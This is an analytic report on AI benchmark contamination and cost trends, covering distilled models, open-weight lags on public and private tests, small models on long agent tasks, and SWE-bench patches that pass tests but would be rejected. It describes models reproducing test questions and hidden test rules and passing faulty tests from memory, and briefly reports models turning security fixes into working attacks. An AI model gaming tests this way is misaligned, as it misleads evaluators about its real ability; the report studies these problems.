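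Contamination could also come from a teacher that was trained on the test. Some models write out test questions without being asked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote the next questions in the test, with answers and, in one case, a typo from the original. If a developer used such a model to generate practice problems, benchmark questions could enter the student's training data without the developer ever collecting them. This is plausible, but the paper did not test it.

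A contaminated teacher may raise a student's score even if its outputs contain no test questions. *Data Laundering* (2024) trained teachers on test questions and distilled them into small students using a different, legitimate dataset. The students scored above chance on the test, while the same kinds of model trained without the teacher did no better than chance. *Training on the Test Model* (2024) found a similar effect in models that rank search results.

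Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tried this with newer language models in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GPQA, including the Diamond questions, and had it answer 3,000 general questions. A 0.6-billion-parameter student trained on those answers rose from 26.3% to 31.3% on GPQA Diamond, while a student of a clean teacher, one not trained on GPQA, stayed at 26.3%. In another version, the teacher wrote only sequences of numbers, and its student reached 29.8%, compared with 28.3% for the student of a clean teacher.

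These differences are small. Five points on GPQA Diamond are ten questions, the standard error of each score is about 3 points, and the students began close to the 25% that guessing would give. Most of the experiments also used a single training run. However, all four students of contaminated teachers improved when they learned from answers to general questions, by an average of 4.8 points, which supports the effect. The teachers had gained more than 30 points from training on the test, so the students gained only about a seventh as much.

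A similar experiment with ARC-Challenge gave clearer results. When the teacher had trained on that benchmark's practice questions, its student scored 8 points higher than the student of a teacher that hadn't. The practice questions are separate from the test, so the gain didn't come from leaked answers. Earlier research cited by Mansurov and colleagues found that a teacher passes traits to a student through number sequences only if the two share a base model. R1's students are less likely to have picked up traits this way, because DeepSeek built them on Qwen and Llama models, which differ from R1's own base model.

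### Whether exposure grows with release date

Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that rising benchmark scores partly reflect rising soft contamination, because training datasets are thousands of times larger than in 2020. But they examined only one model's training data, so they cannot show a trend. A larger dataset contains more duplicates but also more of everything else, and in the MATH experiment fresh text weakened the effect of leaked questions. Growth may therefore do little to inflate scores unless the share of test-like text also rises. That share may well be rising, since developers now deliberately generate large amounts of rephrased and synthetic text.

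There is direct evidence of an increase, but only from two models by one developer, which is too few to establish a trend. On the 63 agent tasks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden test rules on nine, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. When the models were asked to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro included such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6.

The evidence that exposure is uneven is much stronger. The same paper counted how many test questions from 20 benchmarks four base models reproduced word for word, along with the answers, then recalculated each model's average score with those questions marked wrong.

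| Base model | HumanEval reproduced | GSM8K reproduced | Average score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The recalculated scores could be too low, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. The leaks could therefore have inflated ERNIE's score by anywhere from zero to about 17 points. Still, the model with the highest published score of the four also reproduced the most test questions, and a method that keeps only the highest scores would select it. The paper does not relate leakage to a model's size or price, so it does not show whether leakage is more common in cheap models.

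If a trend line starts with a model older than the benchmark, exposure to the test questions can only grow along it. The original GPT-4 came out months before GPQA, so it cannot have trained on the questions, but Phi 4, released 21 months after GPT-4, could have. In the earlier worked example, the true cost falls tenfold a year. If leaked questions add 3 points to the last model's score and nothing to that of the first model, released 21 months earlier, the measured cost falls about 12-fold a year. If they add 10 points, about as much as in the contaminated fine-tuning experiments, it falls about 19-fold a year.

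## Open-weight models on public and private benchmarks

The owners of a private benchmark do not publish its questions, so developers cannot easily train on them or pick the model version that answers them best. If leaked questions and practice inflate some models' public scores more than others', those models should do worse on private benchmarks than their public scores suggest.

WeirdML is a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. In 2026, its team looked for this pattern by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, on nine public and eight private benchmarks. The best open-weight models were about 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

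The difference matters for cost trends because a trend line often starts with an expensive closed model and ends with a cheap open-weight one. If open-weight models take five months to match the closed model on public tests but nine on private tests, a trend based on public scores overstates how fast the cost is falling.

The comparison is only indirect evidence about small or distilled models, though, because an open-weight model is one that anyone can download, whatever its size or training method. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is open-weight but has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini is cheap but closed. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 is both open-weight and small.

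### Measuring the lag

The WeirdML team chose scores on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each score, it noted when the first closed model and the first open-weight model reached it. The lag between the two dates is one data point. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Where these were the first closed and the first open-weight model to reach a score, the lag is 4.3 months. A pair of models counts only once per benchmark, even if it accounts for several scores. This left about 110 data points.

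Most benchmarks lack results for some important models, so an untested model may have been the first to reach a given score. Claude Opus 4.7 judged how likely this was in each case, and the team dropped the doubtful data points. The team overruled Claude several times, always to keep a data point that would otherwise have been dropped.

The team dates each lag by the release of the open-weight model and calls this the backward-looking lag. It measures the age of the gaps that open-weight models are closing now. Dating each lag by the closed model's release would make recent lags look too short, because the only recent gaps with a known length are those that closed quickly. The backward-looking lag doesn't show how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models, which nobody can measure yet.

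A single open-weight model can be the first to match several scores that closed models reached at different times. Suppose closed models reached 20% on a test in March and 40% in December, and the first open-weight model to reach either score gets 41% in January. The lag is ten months for the 20% score and one month for the 40% score. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, Kimi K2.5 accounts for a lag of about ten months, although closed models had first matched its own score less than ten months earlier. The average lag can therefore be longer than the time since closed models first matched the best current open-weight model.

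The measured lag leaves out gaps that are still open. On WeirdML, a model writes programs for 19 machine-learning tasks, with five tries at each. Eleven months after the release of o1-preview, no open-weight model, including R1, had matched OpenAI's o1 models on this benchmark. Such a gap enters the data only when a later model closes it, and it then appears as a long lag with a recent date. This may partly explain why the measured lag has grown since January 2025, when R1 brought it to its lowest point.

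Open-weight models' lag changed in much the same way over time on public and private benchmarks. If their public scores had quickly become more inflated, their lag on private benchmarks should have grown relative to their lag on public ones. But with so few data points, the comparison could easily miss a moderate rise in inflation.

### How much of the difference comes from inflation

Differences in subject matter could explain the whole result. The private benchmarks include abstract puzzles, research-level mathematics and METR's estimates of how long a task a model can complete, while the public ones include school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. When the WeirdML team sorted the benchmarks by skill, the lag was longest for reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private. Open-weight models may really be worse at reasoning, or their public scores in other subjects may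 be inflated, and these data do not show which.

Some closed developers have had a chance to see private questions. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and the testers of ARC-AGI send their questions to closed models through the developers' own services. If this raised closed models' scores, those models reached each level earlier than they otherwise would have, and the measured lag of open-weight models on private benchmarks is too long. WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's measure have fewer issues of this kind, according to a team that runs one of them.

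Hosting may also lengthen the private lag. To keep their questions secret, several evaluators run open-weight models on outside servers whose owners promise not to store data. Faults on these servers can make a model perform slightly worse, and evaluators may not notice.

The public scores are also weaker evidence because developers reported many of them themselves, including about 70% of the GSM8K scores and most of the MMLU scores. Developers tend to choose settings that suit their models, so the effect on the measured lag depends on whether open-weight or closed developers did this more. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, mainly the open-weight models' scores lacked an independent check, which would make the public lag too short. Most of the self-reported scores date from 2023 and 2024, so they affect the current estimate less. Epoch AI ran three of the public benchmarks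 itself, including GPQA Diamond.

Luck probably lengthens both lags, because most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a score early. This effect widens the difference between the two lags only if the private tests are noisier or include even fewer open-weight models.

Most of these problems exaggerate the difference, so inflation probably shortens the public lag by less than four months. But even the private lag may understate the lag on ordinary work. The WeirdML team suspects that developers also train models on the kinds of task found in private benchmarks, since a program can check the answers to many of them. It adds that large closed developers have more business customers and more varied data, and probably worry less about benchmark scores. It describes this as speculation.

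### Developers' claims and held-out tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, avoids some of these problems by running open-weight models on its own servers and using tests the developers have not seen. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, but CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

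The difference came from the choice of tests, not from DeepSeek misreporting its scores. CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek on GPQA Diamond, which also suggests that CAISI had set the model up correctly. The table compares V4 with the closed model it was supposed to match and with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model.

| Test | Access | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
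| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| FrontierScience (science) | public | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| OTIS Mock AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | public | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | public | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | private | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 63% | 46% | |

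V4 matches or beats Opus on science and mathematics but trails it by 16 to 17 points on the two private tests. It also trails by 14 points on the hacking test, which is public, so the gap depends on the type of task as well as on access to the questions.

The two software tests are the closest match in subject. On SWE-bench Verified, a model fixes reported faults in well-known programs. On PortBench, which CAISI built, it rewrites a program in another language. V4 trails Opus by 5 points on the public test and by 16 on the private one. The extra 11 points have a standard error of about 7, so they could be due to chance. The result also depends on the closed model used for comparison, since V4's deficit grows by only about 3 points against Claude Opus 4.8 but by 27 against GPT-5.5.

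GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern as V4. It trails Opus by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 19 on PortBench, the private software test. Doing relatively badly on the private test is therefore not limited to open-weight or Chinese models, and may be common among cheap ones. If so, public benchmarks would make the cost of AI capability appear to fall faster than it does. But PortBench may simply be a harder test, on which any weaker model falls further behind.

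CAISI combines all its results by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. V4 scores 800 on the ability scale and Opus 999, so V4's odds of solving a given task are about a third of Opus's. The calculation weights the five subject areas equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counts for more than any one of the three mathematics tests, on which V4 did well. A different weighting would give a different lag, though CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results.

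CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar discrepancy. Z.ai, another Beijing company, claimed that its open-weight model ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 in overall ability, six months after GPT-5.2's release, so its lag was shorter than V4's.

The same assessment shows that a familiar format can raise scores. CAISI gave the mathematics questions with a prompt, recommended by Z.ai, that tells the model how to lay out its explanation and answer. Without that prompt, scores were 5% to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 by only about 2 points on one of these tests, so the choice of prompt could decide which model comes out ahead.

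Outsiders cannot yet check PortBench, because CAISI has kept the questions private and had not published a detailed description of the test when it released these results. CAISI is also part of the US government, which has an interest in how American and Chinese models compare. Its findings would be stronger if a private software test from another organisation gave the same result.

### The lag on other measures

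Epoch AI estimated a shorter lag. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The four-month lag depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples of its benchmark results and recalculated the index from each. An open-weight model counts as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, so a model with a less certain score passes more easily. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, but the plausible ranges for the two scores overlap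 widely.

Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to public ones. The index also leaves out closed models that companies have built but not released.

For small models, the available figures are Epoch AI's from August 2025, which put the lag at 6 to 7 months on public benchmarks and about 12 months on LM Arena. They cover models that run on a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500. One of these, a July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 52 for OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. But it trailed o1 by 4 points on GPQA Diamond, by 3 on MMLU-Pro and by 16 on LM Arena, which uses a different scale.

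Small models lag by 6 to 7 months on public benchmarks. If their lag grew on private tests by as much as it does for open-weight models in general, it would be about 10 or 11 months. This estimate is right only if the extra lag does not depend on model size, and the comparison of open-weight and closed models cannot show whether it does.

More specialised tests give lags in between. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Few developers are likely to have prepared for this task, although it also requires a model to interpret images, unlike most text benchmarks.

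Several organisations have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills, because defenders want to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports July 2026 results from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, and simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index made up of cybersecurity tests.

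| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | best closed models | 6 to 7 months |

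Much of the cost saving on the narrow tasks appears to be real. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference between models released five months apart. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, a much smaller saving. These figures are based on advertised prices, and tasks that both models always solve are probably among the easier ones. In the long attack on the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for hacking even when it came out. V4 Pro could therefore replace Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks at a fraction of the price, but not in the long attack.

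An average score can also leave out the most important part of a skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, with credit for each stage of an attack. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the credit and GLM-5.2 earned 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target's machine. The best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The test questions are public, so secrecy does not explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse.

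Open-weight models can still do useful work of this kind outside a benchmark. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

These sources report different trends in the lag of open-weight models. UK AISI measured a lag in hacking skills of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026, so that lag seems to have shrunk. Epoch AI's average for all subjects rose from three months to four, and the WeirdML team also found an increase. The studies cover different skills and periods, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

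### Training on closed models' outputs

Some open-weight models may have gained part of their ability from the closed models they trail. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities". Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In October, Anthropic described how it had strengthened its defences against the practice. Developers of closed models also hide their models' written reasoning, which leaves outsiders much less to train on.

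The dispute matters for policy because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that American companies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over Chinese companies. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington wanted measures against distillation to lengthen that lead, but that none could say how long a lead would be enough.

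An accusation of distillation does not show how much a model gained from it, or whether its scores are inflated. A model trained on answers copied from a closed model could improve as genuinely as the models distilled from R1 did. But if the prompts used to collect those answers resembled public benchmarks, the model would improve more on those benchmarks than on other tests, which would fit the longer lag on private tests. Tuning to benchmarks without any distillation would also fit that lag.

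Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks distillation from the strongest closed models is probably a large part of how open-weight developers keep up. But he thinks it is becoming less important, because developers now rely more on reinforcement learning. Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models and describes himself as one of the biggest advocates of open models, expects them to stay 6 to 9 months behind closed models. He also thinks public benchmarks are easier to overfit than the abilities that matter to users.

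Lambert expects open-weight models to stay closest to closed models in coding, where public code is plentiful and programs can check the results. The SWE-bench Verified results support him, with V4 only about 7 points behind GPT-5.5, but on PortBench it trails by 34. Either the lag in coding is longer than public tests suggest, or it depends heavily on the kind of coding.

Kimi K3 completed none of the browser attacks, possibly because distillation did not pass on the skills they require. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* names distillation as a possible explanation. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but the public versions have safeguards meant to block such requests, so outsiders may have had trouble collecting examples of complete attacks to train on. Kimi K3 might equally have failed because Moonshot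 did not train it much for this kind of work.

Better defences against distillation could in principle show how much open-weight developers depend on it. Tom's Hardware suggests that their lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. If Lambert is right about reinforcement learning, the effect should be smaller. But the United States has also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, so a shortage of computing power could equally explain a growing lag.

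## Small models on long, open-ended work

Most of the benchmarks behind the cost trends consist of short questions with one right answer. Many buyers want models for longer work, such as fixing a bug in a large program or operating a computer for an hour. A small model could match an older flagship on the short questions and still do worse on longer work. One way to test this is to take a small model and a large one with the same overall benchmark score and compare them on longer tasks.

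### Pairs with the same index score

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) contains several such pairs. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scores 146.2, compared with 147.3 for o3, an OpenAI flagship released eleven months earlier. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model in Google's Gemini 3 series, scores 150.9, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5.

These matches are rough. The plausible range is 142.7 to 153.8 for GPT-5.4 nano and 144.0 to 157.9 for Gemini 3 Flash. Scores also change between editions of the table. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 143.1 in one edition and 140.5 in the edition that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That difference is larger than the gap within either pair, so all the ECI scores in this section come from a single edition.

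Developers rarely disclose whether a "mini" or "nano" model is distilled. In its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies on openness, gave OpenAI zero on disclosure of how it acquires training data. OpenAI describes the data for o3 and the smaller o4-mini in one general sentence, as public web pages, material from partners, and contributions from users and human trainers. It does not say there whether o4-mini learned from o3. Comparing the pairs can therefore show how small or cheap models do on long work, but not what distillation contributes.

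The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit institute that tests AI agents. METR measures a task's length by the time skilled professionals need for it. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR usually runs a model six times on each one, then fits a logistic curve to the results. In terms of the logarithm of task length, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

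where t is the length of the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The length h is the 50% time horizon, at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon from the same curve. The table shows both, in minutes, from METR's older set of tasks, which covers more of the smaller models.

| Smaller or cheaper model | ECI | 50% and 80% horizon | Older or larger model | ECI | 50% and 80% horizon |
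|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 146.9 | 79 and 16 | o3 | 147.3 | 94 and 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (mid-sized) | 147.2 | 122 and 21 | o3 | 147.3 | 94 and 21 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 140.8 | 45 and 7 | o1 | 142.8 | 41 and 6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 146.2 | none published | o3 | 147.3 | 94 and 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 150.9 | none published | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 138 and 27 |

Where METR has results, the smaller models come fairly close to the larger ones. OpenAI released o4-mini and o3 on the same day, so a difference in age cannot explain the gap between them. From the horizons in the table, the curve predicts success rates on four-hour tasks of about 28% for o4-mini and about 30% for o3. A forum comment in *tdko's Shortform* repeats earlier METR figures that put the horizon at 68 minutes for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4 and 80 minutes for the larger Claude Opus 4. Their ECI scores are 142.6 and 143.4.

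Differences of this size are well within the margin of error. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, mainly because only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to over 20 hours. Two models that attempt the same tasks share some of this error, so the ratio of their horizons is more reliable than either horizon alone. But o3's horizon on METR's newer task set was 121 minutes, a change of 27 minutes, which is nearly twice its lead over o4-mini.

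Models with nearly the same index score can also differ a lot in horizon when neither is small. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 has an ECI of 142.2 and a horizon of 32 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an ECI of 142.0 and a horizon of 56 minutes. A developer's focus on software may affect the horizon more than model size does.

By May 2026, METR had published no time horizon for GPT-5.4 nano or Gemini 3 Flash, so the two pairs that best represent recent cost trends have no direct comparison on this measure. METR has limited capacity and gives priority to models that might pose risks by acting autonomously. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) remeasured only 14 of 33 earlier models and left some out because they were far from the frontier at release. The small models METR has tested were unusually strong for their time, and a typical cheap model might not keep up as well.

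### Puzzles, forecasts and computer use

GPT-5 nano, a very small model, has an ECI of 141.0, three points above GPT-4.5, the largest model in OpenAI's GPT series. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 nano* compares the two on the ARC-AGI puzzles and on ForecastBench, which tests predictions of future events.

| Test | GPT-5 nano | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21% | 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | 1% |
| ForecastBench | 58.6 | 64.4 |

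GPT-5 nano, the smaller model, scores higher on the puzzles, though both models are so close to zero on ARC-AGI-2 that the difference there means little. It probably does better because it reasons at length before it answers, which GPT-4.5 does not. GPT-4.5 scores higher on forecasting, only about two points below the best score of any model. Forecasting draws on knowledge of the world, so this fits the weakness of small models in factual recall.

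The well-known ARC-AGI-1 scores of 76% and 88% for o3 cannot be used to compare it with GPT-5.4 nano, because they belong to a preview version from December 2024. ARC Prize, which runs the test, notes that OpenAI later released a different model under the name o3.

The Decoder's *OpenAI ships GPT-5.4 mini and nano, faster and more capable* lists the results of GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4 on tests in which a model acts through software. The full model has a much higher ECI, 156.1, so the question is whether nano falls further behind on these tests than on science questions.

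| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4's odds divided by nano's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.0% | 88.0% | 82.8% | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 57.7% | 54.4% | 52.4% | 1.2 |
| Toolathlon (use of many tools) | 54.6% | 42.9% | 35.5% | 2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 75.1% | 60.0% | 46.3% | 3.5 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop) | 75.0% | 72.1% | 39.0% | 4.7 |

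Nano trails GPT-5.4 by 10 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 36 on OSWorld-Verified. Percentage points exaggerate the contrast between the two tests, because GPT-5.4 is close to the maximum on GPQA and has little room to pull ahead. The last column accounts for this by using odds, the number of successes per failure. Nano is further behind in odds on command-line work and desktop use than on science questions, but less far behind on the other two agent tests.

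The result for desktop use also depends on the small model. GPT-5.4 mini scores within three points of the full model, while nano scores about half as much as the full model. Task length itself is therefore unlikely to explain nano's low score. Nano may be bad at something specific to this test, such as reading screenshots.

Nano's closest match in that list is the older GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of 145.6. Nano beats it by about 7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, 8 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on Toolathlon, but by only 1 on GPQA Diamond, and trails it by 3 on OSWorld-Verified. A newer small model can evidently be better at agent work than expected from its index score. Developers now train models heavily for such work, and some of that training may suit these particular tests.

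In *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano*, OpenAI recommends nano for sorting and extracting data and for simpler supporting tasks in programming. In Codex, its programming tool, a large model can plan the work and check the result while small models carry out parts of it. This makes small models useful in long projects, but it saves less than the difference in price between the models. If a small model costs a tenth as much as the large one and takes over half the work, the total cost falls by 45%.

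### How small errors add up

A small model can fall behind on long work even if its short-test scores are not inflated. Suppose a task has n steps, every step must go right, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability pⁿ.

| Steps | 99% success per step | 98% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
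| 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2% |

These two models are only one point apart on a test of single-step questions, a gap that is easy to miss, but they are 23 points apart over 100 steps. The first model succeeds half the time on tasks of 69 steps and the second on tasks of 34, so doubling the error rate halves the horizon. By the same arithmetic, if o3 gets 99% of steps right, o4-mini's slightly shorter horizon implies that it gets 98.8% right.

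This shortfall does not count as inflation, because a long task is not equivalent to a short one, but it does reduce what a buyer saves. Suppose the 98% model costs a tenth as much per attempt, and the buyer can tell for free whether an attempt worked. Over 100 steps, the 98% model needs 2.8 times as many attempts for each success, so it is 3.6 times cheaper instead of ten times. At about 227 steps the two models cost the same per success, and on longer tasks the 98% model costs more. A trend based on short questions would show a tenfold saving regardless of task length.

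Real agents can do better than this arithmetic predicts because they can notice and repair mistakes. A model that gets 98% of steps right and repairs half its errors does as well as one that gets 99% right and repairs none. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's horizons, attributes their growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Testing whether small models are worse at repairs than their short-test scores suggest would require comparing their full runs with those of a matched large model.

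Mistakes are not independent either. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all end the same way on only about 3% of tasks. GPT-5 seems to fail many long tasks because it cannot do some part of them, in which case more attempts do not help. A cheap model that lacks a necessary skill never completes the task, so it has no price per success.

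### Patches that pass the tests

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work because they come with clear instructions and a program can check the result. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the work as a whole. The most detailed evidence on this difference comes from software.

On SWE-bench Verified, a model writes a patch (a set of changes to a program's code) and passes if the program's automated tests succeed. But a maintainer has to approve a patch before a project adopts it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the benchmark's programs reviewed 296 patches by five AI models as if the patches were real contributions. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

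Maintainers do not always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted approval rates were 24 points below their test scores (standard error 2.7). Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the fault. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejections. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 of them, covering 27 faults, and found a valid patch for only one fault.

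The study does not show that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had a single attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their patches after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The tasks were also short. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, so the results are weak evidence about projects that take days.

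METR sees only weak evidence that test scores are becoming more inflated. The approval rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error is 5.5 points. With only record-setting models included, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three programs, the approval rate rose faster than the test score.

The gap in points would widen even if the quality of passing patches stayed the same. If maintainers always approve half of them, a rise in the test score from 40% to 70% raises the approval rate from 20% to 35%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 35. But any two models with the same test score would have the same approval rate, so the trend in the cost of reaching a given score would have the right slope.

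The slope would be wrong if maintainers rejected a larger share of the passing patches from small models than from large ones. METR tested no "mini" or "nano" models, so its study can't show whether they do. It does show that models with similar scores can differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of 95 faults and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found that GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than Anthropic's models. Size does not obviously explain the difference. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.5, released four months after Opus 4, passed on 63 and improved on the larger model mostly in code quality.

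Adding a small model to a study of this kind would be simple, but the study could detect only a large difference in approval rates. With about 60 passing patches per model, the standard error of the difference between two models is up to 9 percentage points.

### Faulty tests and memorised fixes

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Some tests reject correct patches, which lowers scores, and models have seen some of the problems and their solutions in training, which raises scores.

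OpenAI looked for faulty tests in the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
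| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests call a new function named get_annotation, but the description given to the model never mentions that name, so a model can fix the bug correctly and still fail because it chose a different name. In another, the tests check all three bugs that the original patch fixed, but the description covers only one.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% were flawed. The 16% is a minimum under OpenAI's criteria, because OpenAI did not review the problems that o3 solved reliably. A model that passed every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

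Memory matters most on the faulty problems, because a model trained on the original fix can reproduce what the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a setting called edit_only, which the description does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the program had introduced this setting in a particular version. The 31 problems are worth 6 points on the benchmark, though luck or a good guess may account for some of the solutions.

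Two models with the same score can therefore differ in skill. Suppose each passes 375 of the 500 problems, but the first passes none of the 82 faulty ones, while the second passes 31 of them from memory. Of the 418 sound problems, the first model passes 90% and the second 82%.

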